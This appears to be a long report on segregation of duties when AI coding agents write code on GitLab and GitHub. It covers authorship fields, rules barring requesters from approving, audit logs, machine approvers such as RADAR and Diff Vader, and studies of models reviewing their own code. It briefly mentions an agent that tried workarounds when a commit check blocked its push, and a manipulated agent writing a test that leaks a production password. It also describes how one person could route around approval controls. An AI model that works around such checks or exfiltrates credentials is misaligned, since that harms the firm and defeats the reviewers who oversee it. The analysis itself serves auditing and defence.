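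Even then, GitLab warns that rebasing can bypass the restriction. Rebasing rewrites commits so that they follow on from newer code, and it replaces the committer's name with that of whoever does it. If a colleague rebases the merge request, Asha may no longer count as a committer and may be able to approve it. When an agent rebases through GitLab's programming interface, GitLab records the person who started the agent as the committer. Asha still can't approve if she started the agent, but if Chen started it, the new commits would carry Chen's name.

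GitLab's audit events, the log entries it keeps for security and compliance, follow a different convention. Since release 19.3, when an event comes from an agent's token, `author_id` identifies the service account, and `author_name` contains the account's name followed by "on behalf of" and Asha's username. Three more fields, `human_author_id`, `human_author_name` and `human_author_username`, identify her separately. GitLab includes them when it streams events to a customer's own systems, so the bank can search for her without parsing `author_name`.

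GitLab's audit events used to name only the human. *Attribute audit events to service account with human author* describes the problem and the fix, which GitLab first put behind a switch that was off by default. A second GitLab change, *Record human author on AI audit events under composite identity*, applies the same fix to a separate log of agent activity, where events had not identified the service account. It adds the human's details last so that data arriving with the event cannot overwrite them.

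GitLab began gradually turning on the first change for its hosted service on 6 August 2026, starting with its own projects and 1 per cent of customers' groups. GitLab's *[FF] composite_identity_audit_event_attribution*, the record of that work, notes that the log would contain both conventions during the rollout. An auditor who samples the whole of 2026 could therefore find Asha listed as the author of an agent's action in June and the service account as the author of a similar one in October. The merge request still lists Asha as the author, because GitLab uses "author" there for the person who is not allowed to approve the change, and in the log for the account that acted.

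### How GitLab changed its mind

*GitLab Duo Workflow* (Griffith and Wawrzyniak, 2024) sets out the design for GitLab's first coding agent. In the version running by October 2024, the agent used the human's token. GitLab originally planned for the next version to use a composite token, and for the output to belong to "a machine user". The design set four requirements for the agent's token, none of which concerned who could approve the result. The agent's work had to be auditable, the agent could not exceed the user's access, administrators had to be able to shut it out of projects, and the token had to last as long as the job.

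The feature proposal, GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, likewise proposed making "a designated Duo service account" the author and attaching the human's identity for auditing. A prototype from January 2025, GitLab's *[PoC] Duo Workflow in CI should use a Composite Identity*, was meant to associate every contribution with such an account. GitLab released the feature to customers that month, in an integration with Amazon's coding agent.

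GitLab's documentation for release 17.9 called the service account the "primary author" and the human the "secondary author", and GitLab kept those labels in release 18.3 for its own agent, `@duo-developer`. In late 2025, GitLab's *Activity feed incorrectly attributes MR updates to human user* still described a new merge request as "correctly" attributed to the service account. The current documentation makes the human the primary author and the service account the secondary one. In a new passage on compliance, GitLab argues that prompting the agent is equivalent to writing the code.

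The token works as before and still belongs to the service account. GitLab changed only who counts as the author when somebody tries to approve the change. It had designed composite identity to control access and make agents visible. The original labels served both purposes but not segregation of duties, because they let the requester approve the change.

GitLab's software now treats the human as the current user whenever a composite token makes a request, so developers have to restore the agent's name wherever it belongs. GitLab's *Properly attribute authorship to the Composite Identity SA for DAP* notes that the human appeared as author by default, which in most cases was not what people expected. GitLab's *Fix SA attribution* corrects the opposite error, which credited a person's own commit to the service account after that person had assigned the agent to an issue. This error is arguably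 worse for an auditor, since the record then attributes human-written code to a machine.

Existing controls also had to be fixed. Some firms turn on a rule that rejects code from unverified users. At first, the rule compared the name on an agent's commit only with the service account. Because the commit also named a human, the push failed, and the agent tried workarounds. GitLab's *Add composite identity checks for commit* changes the rule to check the linked human instead.

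GitLab is preparing to record the human who started a session as the author of the comments the agent posts, which would remove the agent's name from one more part of the record. The change would apply only when two switches are both on.

### Changes that fall outside the design

GitLab does not apply composite identity to its agent chat, in either the code editor or the browser. If Asha uses the chat to write the fee rule and then commits and pushes the code herself, every field shows her name. She still cannot approve her own merge request, so duties remain separate, but the fields don't show that an agent was involved. A trailer in the commit message can record that. GitLab's *Fix flaky spec in spec/requests/api/merge_requests_spec.rb*, a repair to one of the company's own tests, has a trailer that lists the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as co-author.

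Commits that GitLab signs cause a subtler problem for its ban on approval by committers. When someone creates a commit through GitLab's web interface or API, GitLab can sign it only with its own key, because it does not hold the user's. The committer field then contains GitLab's address. GitLab acknowledges that the ban relies on that field, and for these commits it uses the Git author instead.

A single field then has to show who wrote the code and determine who can't approve it. If it names the agent's service account, a reader can see that an agent wrote the code, but the committer setting no longer stops Asha from approving it. If it names Asha, the setting stops her, but the commit doesn't show that an agent was involved. When Asha is also the merge request's author, the first setting still stops her, so the danger is greatest when an agent adds commits to somebody else's merge request.

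The view also assumes that somebody prompted the agent. GitLab's *DAP reviewer assignment* concerns an agent that chooses reviewers when a merge request is ready. The human in the agent's token used to be the merge request's author, but under a newer arrangement it is whoever marked the merge request as ready. This agent writes no code, but if the bank attached a code-writing agent to the same event, Ben could click a button and become the committer of code he had never asked for. It would be hard to treat him as the author on the grounds that he prompted the agent, because he gave no prompt.

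The token for a scheduled automation contains no user ID. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity* introduces an experimental first version of such a token, which lasts an hour. The service account's role is the only limit on what the agent can do. GitLab labels each run as started by a human, a system event or a schedule, and later code cannot overwrite the label.

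In these cases GitLab makes the service account both author and committer. Suppose the nightly check that Asha set up in April runs on GitLab and opens a merge request in November. Neither approval setting excludes Asha, so she can approve the work of an automation she designed if she is otherwise eligible. GitHub avoids this by naming the automation's creator. GitLab logs the creation of triggers and changes to them, so a bank can find out who set one up, but it would need its own rule to stop that person from approving. It would also have to check that nobody had exempted the service account from its approval policies, which GitLab's *Service Account & Access Token Exceptions for Merge Request Approval Policies* allows.

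### Whether the agent's name gets lost

One objection is that naming Asha as the author hides who wrote the code. A version of this objection appears in GitLab's own issue tracker, about a tool that generates fixes for security flaws. The tool put both the commit and the merge request in the name of the user who started it. According to the issue, customers may need to know, for liability and regulatory reasons, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. The proposed fix is to use a bot account as the Git author and committer, and eventually as the merge request's author too.

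The proposal would solve the visibility problem but bring back the approval problem. If a bot were the merge request's author, the user who started the tool could approve its work, and if a bot were also the committer, the second setting would not stop that user either. Naming the bot only as the Git author avoids both problems. GitLab now does this for agents on its runners, and its best reply to the objection is that the agent's name still appears in the Git author field and in the audit events.

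The reply is sound, but the agent is less prominent than the human. A reviewer who looks only at the merge request's author sees Asha and has to open the commits to find the service account. The Git author is also free text, so it is weaker evidence than a record of an authenticated action. Session records are better evidence because they show which user a run belonged to, but GitLab deletes them after a retention period. The separate log of agents' activity exists only if the bank turned on its storage beforehand. A bank that expects questions a year later should copy these records elsewhere.

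Keeping the agent's name in the commit can also be useful before a merge. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes a request from a customer whose merge requests need one approval from someone other than the author. The customer wants to require two human approvals when a merge request contains commits by an AI service account. GitLab had no built-in way to do this, but a rule could use the Git author field to identify those commits. Asha could not give either approval, because GitLab lists her as the merge request's author.

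## Treating the agent as the author and barring its requester from approving

GitHub's rules also call for somebody other than Asha to approve the fee change, but they don't treat her as the author. When GitHub's own agent, Copilot cloud agent, writes a change, Copilot is the author of both the commits and the pull request. A separate rule stops the person who asked for the change from supplying the required approval.

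### The case for the agent's name

Suppose customers complain next February that fees ending in exactly half a penny round the wrong way. An engineer looks up the faulty line in Git's history, finds the agent's name next to it, and knows to look for a prompt and a session log. If Asha's name were there instead, the engineer would ask her about a decision she never made. If the bank finds that the model often makes this mistake, it can search for every commit that lists the agent as author.

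Tietze (2025), in *Be Honest When Claude Code Writes Your Software*, gives developers settings that put "Claude Code" in the author and committer fields, where Git would otherwise put their own names. The settings also turn off the trailer that names the model as co-author. Unless Asha adds a trailer for herself, such a commit names no human. She opens the pull request from her own account, so GitHub still stops her from approving it. On GitLab, though, the same settings would weaken the optional ban on approval by committers, because that ban relies on the committer field.

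Some developers want the human recorded as the author instead. In *Allow Disabling Cursor as Co-Author In Cloud Agents*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one user writes that "the human is the author and the human is the one responsible". But a bank can hold Asha responsible for code without recording that she wrote it. Another user complains that many tools read only the primary author, and that some audit trails rely on the Git author being the person responsible. If a bank's script only checks that the Git author and the approver are different, it would pass a change with "Copilot" as author and "Asha" as approver, even though only one human had seen it. A bank that names agents as authors has to find such scripts and rewrite them.

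GitHub has moved slightly towards these users. Its automatic release notes used to credit Copilot alone for a merged pull request. Since June 2026, according to GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), they list the developer "with" Copilot. GitHub made the change to recognize the developer, but Copilot still opens the pull request.

### What Copilot leaves in the record

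Asha can start the Copilot agent by assigning it an issue, GitHub's name for a ticket. GitHub accepts such requests only from people with write access to the repository. Copilot creates a branch, pushes commits only to that branch, and opens a draft pull request. It cannot mark the pull request as ready for review, approve it, or merge it.

Farrag and Saber found that, despite the ban on merging, GitHub's Copilot app offers "agent merge", which lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub allows. The platform's other rules still apply, but the human gives an instruction in advance instead of clicking the merge button.

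Each commit names Copilot as author and Asha as co-author. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced a trailer, `Agent-Logs-Url`, that links the commit to the log of the session that produced it. The log shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can view these cloud sessions, including the prompts, and users can archive but not delete them. If Asha had asked for code that skims fractions of a penny, Ben could read her request. He can't rely on this for sessions on her own machine, because she can delete them and GitHub doesn't share them by default.

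Copilot has signed its commits since April 2026. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) explains that the signature confirms that the agent made the commit and that nobody has tampered with it. The co-author line is part of the signed commit, so nobody can later replace Asha's name with Ben's without invalidating the signature. Signing also lets Copilot work in repositories that accept only signed commits.

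Farrag and Saber found two agent markers in the event lists of GitHub's audit log, a field called `actor_is_agent` and another, `agent_session_id`, that links an event to the agent's session. The second is listed for only one kind of event, the creation of a pull request. An auditor can therefore use the log to find the session from the pull request's creation, but needs the commit trailers to trace the agent's later edits.

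### How the rule about requesters changed

In July 2025, while the agent was in public preview, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* said that users who started a pull request by assigning an issue to Copilot "won't be able to approve" it. By spring 2026, GitHub had extended the rule to anyone who asked Copilot to create a pull request, whether or not they had assigned an issue. It had also changed the rule to let requesters approve these pull requests, but their approval "won't count toward the required number" of approvals.

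The first revision closed a gap in the wording, since Asha could ask Copilot for the fee change in a comment without assigning an issue. GitHub's pages don't show whether the software ever had the same gap.

If Asha can submit an approving review, anyone who later reads the pull request may see two approvals, hers and Ben's, of which GitHub counted only Ben's. If a merged change has only Asha's approval, the required-approvals rule must have been off or somebody must have bypassed it, and an auditor should ask which.

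GitHub describes the rule in two ways. Its current page, *Review output from Copilot*, is addressed to the person whose review Copilot has requested and warns that "your approval of a Copilot pull request won't count". GitHub's page on the agent's risks still describes the rule as preventing the requester from approving. So does *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, a training unit from GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, which gives independent review as the reason. Under either version, Asha cannot be the only approver. But a bank that writes "the requester cannot approve" into its own control description may have to explain a screen that appears to show the requester approving.

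None of these versions covers a reviewer who asks for more code. Suppose Ben notices the mistake with refunds while reviewing the fee change and comments to tell Copilot to fix it. GitHub names him as co-author of the new commit because he requested it. But the documented bar applies to the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request, Asha, so Ben's approval apparently still counts, even for lines that he requested and nobody else has approved. For a small correction, this is much like a human author taking a reviewer's suggestion. A bank under Article 17 of the EU rules has more reason to worry, and could use the co-author trailers to find such commits and send them to a third person.

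Ben can at least tell when he has become a requester. Since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent*, Copilot has acted on comments on its pull requests only when someone with write access mentions `@copilot`. In July 2025 it considered every comment there from people with write access and decided whether to act on it, so a passing remark might have prompted it to write new code.

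### Automations and their creators

GitHub introduced automations in June (*Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). One of its examples is a nightly job that looks for failing tests, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request, much like the check Asha set up for the fee code. Here GitHub comes closer to GitLab's view. According to *About Copilot automations*, GitHub attributes both the pull request and the code to the person who created the automation, and bars that person from approving the pull request, just as if they had opened it themselves.

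Treating an automation's creator as the requester is reasonable for a nightly schedule, because nobody else is involved in the run. Since August, however, a comment can also start an automation (GitHub, 2026). If Asha creates one that rewrites fee code whenever a colleague comments with a certain phrase, and Ben does so, the pull request carries Asha's name. The documented rule bars her from approving it but does not mention Ben, who asked for the change.

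The bank may also struggle to review what Asha set up. Any user with write access can create an automation, and nobody else can see it, not even the repository's administrators. GitHub stores automations outside Git, so they have no version history alongside the code and no pull request of their own. Colleagues can read the prompt in each run's session log, but by then the automation has already acted. This design makes it hard to follow COSO's advice to put prompts through version control and approval, unless the bank keeps an approved copy of each prompt elsewhere and compares it with the logs.

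### What the rule needs in order to work

Discounting Asha's approval makes a difference only if the bank requires approvals before a merge. With that rule off, a human still has to merge Copilot's pull request, but Asha can mark the draft as ready and merge it herself without involving Ben. Farrag and Saber add that branch protection does not by default bind people with administrator or bypass permissions, so the rule may not stop Asha if she has those. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) also describes an option, off by default, that lets Copilot's own approval count toward the requirement.

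Barring the requester from approving also requires GitHub to have a record of who made the request. It has one for Copilot because it runs both the agent and the platform. Asha assigns the issue from her GitHub account, and GitHub can later compare that account with the approver's. An agent from another company usually acts on GitHub through a bot account that can push code and open pull requests, and Asha may have made her request in a chat program, a ticketing tool or the vendor's website. If she then approves the change, GitHub compares her account with the bot's and counts her approval because the two differ, even though she is the only human involved in the change.

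The missing link between an agent's pull request and a person also affects GitHub's billing. When a review starts automatically on a pull request from a bot, including Copilot cloud agent, GitHub (2026) has no licensed account to attribute the review to, so it lets firms bill the cost directly to the organisation. Segregation of duties cannot be handled this way, because it requires barring a particular person from approving.

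A thread on Cursor's forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, shows that GitHub compares only accounts when it blocks self-approval. A user had set up an automation to approve low-risk changes, but it could not approve changes written by the user's other automations. Cursor's staff explained that all Cursor automations shared one bot account at the time, and that GitHub does not let the same account create and approve a pull request. They suggested connecting a personal GitHub account, so that the pull request would be in the user's name and the approval in the bot's. GitHub would then accept the approval, even though the same user had set up both automations.

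Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for giving Claude work in the chat program Slack, shows this gap plainly. The Claude GitHub App opens every pull request, no matter who requested it, and by default anyone in the Slack channel can make a request. Each commit and pull request from a channel links back to the original Slack thread, so an auditor who follows the link can identify Asha as the requester. But GitHub doesn't use that link when it checks approvals. If the bank requires one approval, Asha can request the fee change in Slack and then approve it on GitHub.

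On a related problem, Anthropic advises users who don't want Claude to approve or merge pull requests to turn on branch protection, because a sentence in the task is "an instruction Claude can lose track of, not a control". A policy that tells Asha not to approve her own requests has the same weakness. The bank could require two approvals on the branch, so that Ben would also have to approve even if Asha's approval counts. Or it could write an automatic check that fails when the person who requested the change is its only approver.

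The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warns that Claude Tag's permissions belong to the agent, not the requester. Someone who cannot open a repository can ask Claude to read it, and the request succeeds if the channel has access. GitLab's composite identity blocks this by checking the permissions of both the agent and the requester. When an agent has its own account, GitHub does not take the requester into account in determining what the agent may read or who may approve the result.

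Security tools may not detect the second problem. Palo Alto Networks' *Requestors allowed to self-approve pull requests on default branch* describes a check for repositories where people can approve their own changes. It rates the weakness as medium and warns that an attacker who took over one such account could get code into production. But the company uses "requestor" to mean the person who opened the pull request. If a bot opened it at Asha's request, this check would not flag her approval, yet an attacker with her password could do the same damage.

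### How other agents fill in the names

Vendors differ on where they record the agent's name and where they record the requester's, and several let the customer choose. The last column of the table applies if the bank requires one approval on GitHub and has added no checks of its own.

| Agent | Commit author | Who opens the pull request | Does GitHub exclude the requester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent, assigned task | Copilot, with the requester as co-author | Copilot | Yes |
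| Claude Tag | Claude app | Claude app | No |
| Claude Code on the developer's machine | Developer, with the model as co-author by default | Developer | Yes |
| Devin | Devin, the user or both, by setting | Devin or a linked user, by setting | Only if the pull request is in the requester's name |
| Cursor cloud agent | Cursor Agent, with the requester as co-author | Cursor's bot or a connected user | Only if the pull request is in the requester's name |

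Devin offers the most choice. Its documentation lists six ways to divide a commit's author, co-author and committer between the agent and the user, and a separate setting for who opens the pull request. Under "User", Devin opens it in Asha's name if she has linked her GitHub account, and in its own name if she hasn't. A developer who never linked an account could therefore approve a change she requested, which GitHub would block if she had linked one. "User only" closes this gap by failing when there is no linked account, although automations still fall back to Devin's name. A bank can combine "User only" with Devin as commit author, so that Git records the agent's authorship while GitHub prevents Asha from approving the change.

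Another of Devin's settings could undo this. It lets the agent open a pull request as somebody who took part in the session but did not start it. If Asha asks for the fee change and Ben adds a remark in the session, the pull request could be opened in Ben's name. GitHub would then bar Ben from approving it and accept Asha's approval.

Cursor's cloud agents always commit as "Cursor Agent" and name the person who started the session in a co-author trailer. Cursor's staff say in *Commit attribution opt-out ignored* that users cannot turn this off, although they can turn off the "Made with Cursor" trailer from the agent on a developer's own machine. But if a bank hosts Cursor's agents itself, staff say in *Cursor Cloud Self Hosted*, the commit carries whatever name and credentials the bank's machine has, and the co-author trailer depends on whether the bank has installed the script that adds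 it.

That script can also leave the wrong name in place. On Cursor's forum, the user ypark reported that the agent sometimes copied a colleague's co-author line from earlier commits. The script found a co-author already listed and did not add the real one. Cursor's staff confirmed the bug. If the bank had built its own check on these co-author lines, the agent could name Ben as the requester of Asha's change, and the check would bar Ben and let Asha approve it. The requester's name is safer in a record that the agent cannot write to.

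Anthropic also makes Claude Code, which, unlike Claude Tag, acts through the human's GitHub account. *Use Claude Code on the web* explains that even cloud sessions can reach any repository the connected account can see. Farrag and Saber found that Claude Code's replies to reviewers also appear under the human's name, with only a label in the text to mark them as the agent's. If Ben asks on the pull request why refunds round differently, the answer may appear to come from Asha even though she has not read the question. Segregation of duties still holds because GitHub treats Asha as the author, but Ben may take the answer as evidence that she understands the code.

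The trailers have no common format either. Farrag and Saber found no common format for agent authorship in Git's or GitHub's documentation. The Linux kernel project has introduced an "Assisted-by" line, but Cursor's staff acknowledge in *Fix auto commit ammend of cursor to match Linux kernel recommendations* that their product uses different wording. A bank that uses agents from three vendors needs three searches to find their commits, and will still miss any made with the trailer turned off.

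### The click before the tests run

GitHub asks for one more human action on Copilot's changes, which is easy to confuse with approval. Firms use GitHub Actions to run automated jobs called workflows, which test code and may also deploy it. When Copilot pushes a change, these workflows do not run until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

The button protects the passwords and access tokens that the bank's workflows can hold. A pull request can alter the files that define those workflows. A careless or manipulated agent could also write a test that sends a production password to an outside server as soon as it runs, before anyone merges the code. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* compares Copilot to an outside contributor to an open-source project. GitHub tells users to inspect the changes, especially those to workflow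 files, before clicking.

The click does not contribute to segregation of duties. Asha has write access, so she can click the button herself, and the click does not count towards the required approvals. Although the button's label includes the word "approve", an auditor should not accept the click as evidence that somebody approved the change.

In March 2026 GitHub gave repository administrators a setting to skip the click, because waiting for it delays the test results. The click remains the default, and the setting doesn't affect who may approve the merge. Skipping the click lets Ben see whether the tests passed before he starts reading, but it also lets code no human has read run with whatever access the workflows have. Since each repository has its own setting, a bank could skip the click where workflows only run tests and keep it where they have production credentials.

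### The same empty chair

GitLab and GitHub can both be set so that Asha's approval cannot release the fee change. On the night Ben is away, the bank then has to find a second person to approve it, however carefully Asha has read the agent's code. A bank with thousands of developers can usually find someone by morning, but a firm with a single developer has nobody else to ask, and a team whose agents write code faster than colleagues can read it will be short of approvers every day.

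## Letting one person, or a machine, supply the approval

A firm with too few approvers can pay an outsider to review its code, or it can argue that its existing arrangements already serve the rule's purpose. Coding agents have given rise to two such arguments. The first is that the agent wrote the change, so the person who prompted it and then read the result is already the second party. The second is that a low-risk change needs no human approval if the firm has tested automated controls that do the approver's work. Large firms with plenty of developers make the second argument too.

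### The requester as second reader

The first argument has merit, because Asha reads the agent's code more or less fresh and already knows what she wanted, while Ben has to work that out. If the agent rounded each day's total instead of each fee, Ben might see tidy code with passing tests and approve it, but Asha would notice that it wasn't what she had asked for. She is still the wrong person to check for anything she forgot to ask for.

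A rule at the backup company Rewind comes close to this view. North (2026), in *Review is the bottleneck now*, describes an AI reviewer there, Diff Vader, that can approve low-risk pull requests. If an agent wrote the change, a human must click the merge button and becomes "the accountable shipping engineer". North counts this as separation of duties under the change-management part of SOC 2, because no bot both writes and ships a change alone.

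As North states it, the rule doesn't exclude the person who prompted the agent. Asha could request a change, get Diff Vader's approval and merge it herself. The rule stops software from acting without a person, but it still lets one person act without a second, which segregation of duties is meant to prevent.

### Machines that approve

Automatic approval is older than today's agents. WordPress VIP's *Auto approvals* (2021) describes a bot that approves a pull request if it contains only harmless kinds of change, such as changes to white space in PHP code. A program can check for these using fixed rules, whereas the newer products rely on a language model's judgement of what the code does.

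Since September 2026, Copilot code review has been able to submit approvals that count towards the required-approvals rule. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request looks ready, but GitHub counts this as an approval only if administrators have turned the feature on. An enterprise can forbid Copilot approvals everywhere, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths, so a bank could allow them for documentation and exclude the fee code. If somebody pushes a new commit after Copilot approves, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. The feature is still in public preview.

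GitHub's announcement does not exclude changes written by Copilot's own coding agent. Suppose the bank requires one approval and has turned the feature on for the fee code. Asha asks the agent for the new rounding rule. GitHub does not count her approval because she requested the change, but Copilot code review could apparently supply the required approval, and Asha could then merge. She would be the only human involved, even though GitHub had enforced its rule against approval by the requester.

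Cursor sells a similar product. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes an agent that can classify each pull request by risk and approve those that meet the customer's criteria and fall within a maximum risk level. The agent can consider the results of Cursor's separate bug and security reviewers, and waits up to about eight minutes for them to finish. If a reviewer hasn't started on the latest commit or has skipped it, the agent decides without that reviewer. Cursor tells customers that the product does not replace a full code review, but it may be the only review a change gets on a branch that requires one approval.

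Cursor evidently expects one agent to approve another's work. In *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*, a post on Cursor's forum, Reid_Greer reported that the approving agent had refused a low-risk change from a cloud agent. It refused because the bug reviewer, which had found no issues, had not left a comment. The replies treated the refusal as a fault, and a later reply announced a fix.

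In many projects, agents' changes are already reviewed only by other agents, or by nobody. Among agent-written pull requests that received a review, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.63 per cent had reviews only from agents and 8.08 per cent only from people. In projects that merge some changes unreviewed, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed but only 25 per cent of their bug fixes, which suggests that the projects were choosing what to review by perceived risk. These figures cover only recorded reviews, so they miss anyone who read the code and left no comment.

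### What the results can support

Meta has published the most data. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51 per cent in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share that got a review within 24 hours fell. Meta's answer is a system called RADAR. For most changes written by AI, it applies three checks in turn:

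- Fixed rules reject certain kinds of code and any source without a good record.
- A statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause an incident.
- A language model reads the code and must place every part of it in a safe category, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten.

An approved change then waits for a set period, during which a human can still reject it.

RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 by the time of the study. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. Adams and colleagues present these results as observational. RADAR picks out the changes least likely to fail, so they should have fewer reverts and incidents whoever approves them. To compare machine approval with human approval, Meta would have to randomly assign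 similar low-risk changes to one or the other.

For a bank, the fixed rules matter more than the rates. RADAR does not approve code within the scope of Sarbanes-Oxley, which at the bank would include the program that calculates Asha's fees. The more than 331,000 merged changes therefore provide no direct evidence about machine approval of such code.

Smaller firms have published weaker evidence. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that an AI reviewer at Customer.io, a messaging company, approves over 60 per cent of pull requests, and that 500 of those approvals led to no production incidents. The true incident rate could still be as high as six in a thousand. At Rewind, human reviewers agreed with the bot Diff Vader's approvals about 99 per cent of the time, but North had only two weeks of data, including one week from a trial in which the bot's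 verdicts had no effect.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company approves more than 19 per cent of pull requests with no human reviewer. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 changes written by Claude went to production after Intercom's system reviewed and approved them. Intercom also reports that developers reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written backend changes, against 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. That comparison is between authors, so it is of little use in deciding who should approve changes. Intercom adds that humans had approved all the product changes that caused past outages. This doesn't help either, because if humans approved everything in those years, they would have approved the changes that caused outages too.

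Intercom consulted its auditors, Schellman, before expanding the system, and says it worked with them to confirm that the process and its evidence meet SOC 2 and other frameworks. The claim is plausible for SOC 2, whose change-management criterion names only "the entity" as the approver, but it rests on Intercom's account rather than an auditor's published opinion. Other firms are still working out how to do this. RK, in *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, asked users of the compliance software Vanta how to stop its tests from flagging every machine-approved merge as an exception, and whether anyone had passed an audit with machine approvals.

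### How much one person controls

Protection against fraud depends on how many things Asha would have to control to get penny-skimming code into the protected branch. If she may approve code she prompted the agent to write, the agent is the only obstacle. A machine approver adds a second obstacle, but how much it helps depends on who controls its instructions.

On Cursor's Team plan, every team member can edit the approving agent. Asha could loosen its criteria, get her change approved, and then restore the criteria. She would have written the prompt, set the policy and in effect approved the change herself, even though the record would show a separate approver. On the Enterprise plan, only administrators can edit the agent, so only they could do this.

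Customers can also keep approval policies as files in the repository, and these override the risk threshold. If a pull request changes a policy file, Cursor's agent either applies the version already on the base branch (the branch the pull request would merge into) or requires human review. Asha therefore can't relax the policy and benefit from the change in the same pull request. She might still relax it in one pull request and benefit in the next, unless a human has to approve the first. Rewind always requires a human to approve changes to the rules on who may approve.

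If the bank prevents Asha from changing the policy, she has to disguise her change well enough to pass the machine's review. The machine can't be bribed and doesn't get tired, so in some ways it is a better check than Ben. But she can practise on it. Engineers at Rewind can run Diff Vader's reviewers on their own computers, under the same rules, in about two minutes. This lets honest engineers fix mistakes early, but it would also let a dishonest one try different disguises until one passed. Asha could lose her job if she tried to fool Ben and failed, but she would lose only two minutes on a failed local run unless somebody logs and reads those runs.

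SLSA lets a firm exempt authorised automation, which SLSA calls a trusted robot, from two-person review if the robot's identity and codebase "cannot be unilaterally influenced". SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside packages that a project uses. A developer can turn Dependabot on but can't use it to write a new way to calculate fees. That would require changing Dependabot's program, which no single person should be able to do.

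A prompted agent may satisfy the wording of the definition, since Asha can't change Copilot's program or its account and the definition doesn't mention prompts. But it is hard to see how the agent satisfies the purpose. An older bot did what its code determined, whereas the prompt determines much of what an agent does. If Asha can get any change she describes, she can influence the result on her own. Level 4 exists to guard against "unilateral changes" that would subvert the organisation's intent, and an exception for an agent that takes her requests would allow them.

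The exception fits an agent with fixed instructions better. If two people had to approve any edit to the prompt for the nightly fee check, Asha could not redirect the agent by changing the prompt on her own. She might still be able to redirect it through the tickets, comments or files it reads. The exception also seems to cover only what a robot contributes, so the robot's review would still not count when Asha writes the code.

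### Shared blind spots

For honest errors, independence means that the reviewer should not miss the same things as the author. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 per cent of changes contain a defect and an independent reviewer misses 40 per cent of defects. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are defective and the reviewer misses 40 of them, or 4 per cent of all changes.

Now suppose the reviewer shares half the author's blind spots, so that 50 of the 100 defects are invisible to both. The reviewer misses all 50, plus 40 per cent of the other 50, which makes 70. So 7 per cent of changes slip through. In general:

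share that slips through = d × [s + (1 − s) × m]

Here d is the share of changes with a defect, s is the share of defects that the reviewer cannot see because the author couldn't either, and m is the share of the remaining defects that the reviewer misses.

A skilled reviewer with a large s can let through more defects than a less skilled but independent one. If s is one half, a reviewer who catches every defect outside the shared blind spots still lets 5 per cent through, which is worse than the independent reviewer who misses 40 per cent. A careless reviewer can do worse still, even if independent. If Ben is rushed and misses 80 per cent of defects, 8 per cent get through, and the bank would do better with the machine that shares half the author's blind spots.

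No study has measured s for a bank's code, but several are relevant. In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 and 2.5 in Python 3, so a careless conversion runs without an error but returns different numbers, which would matter to a bank in a fee calculation. Reddy and colleagues then showed each model the old code and its own conversion, without saying who had written the conversion, and asked whether the two behaved the same. In 83 of the 262 cases where the behaviour had silently changed, or 31.7 per cent, the model wrongly classed the two versions as equivalent.

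Results varied widely between models. Some caught all their own errors of this kind, and one caught none, even when it had correctly explained how division differs between the two versions. If a bank used that model as both author and reviewer, the review would not catch such errors. The models are now old and the programs had at most ten lines, so the rates may not hold for newer models or longer programs. The variation is still a reason for a bank to test the model it plans to use.

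How a firm presents the code to the reviewer may matter too. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui on 14 open models, which often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from someone else, with such failures averaging 64.5 per cent. *Coding Triangle* (2025) found that the model DeepSeek-V3 tended to judge its own solutions correct. A firm that uses one model to write and review code should at least start the review in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code.

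Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) by Claude Opus 4.6. In one round, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two sessions of Claude found 64. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model.

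Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with the roughly 54 expected if their misses had been independent. Song's figures show blind spots that two reviewers share, which is not quite the same as s. Claude planted the errors on purpose, so they may differ from the ones it makes by accident. All the material was in Korean, and nobody manually checked the program that matched findings to errors.

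Using a different model as the reviewer can also make the code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then had each model review both its own solutions and the other's without running them. The reviewer returned either the original program or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
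|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
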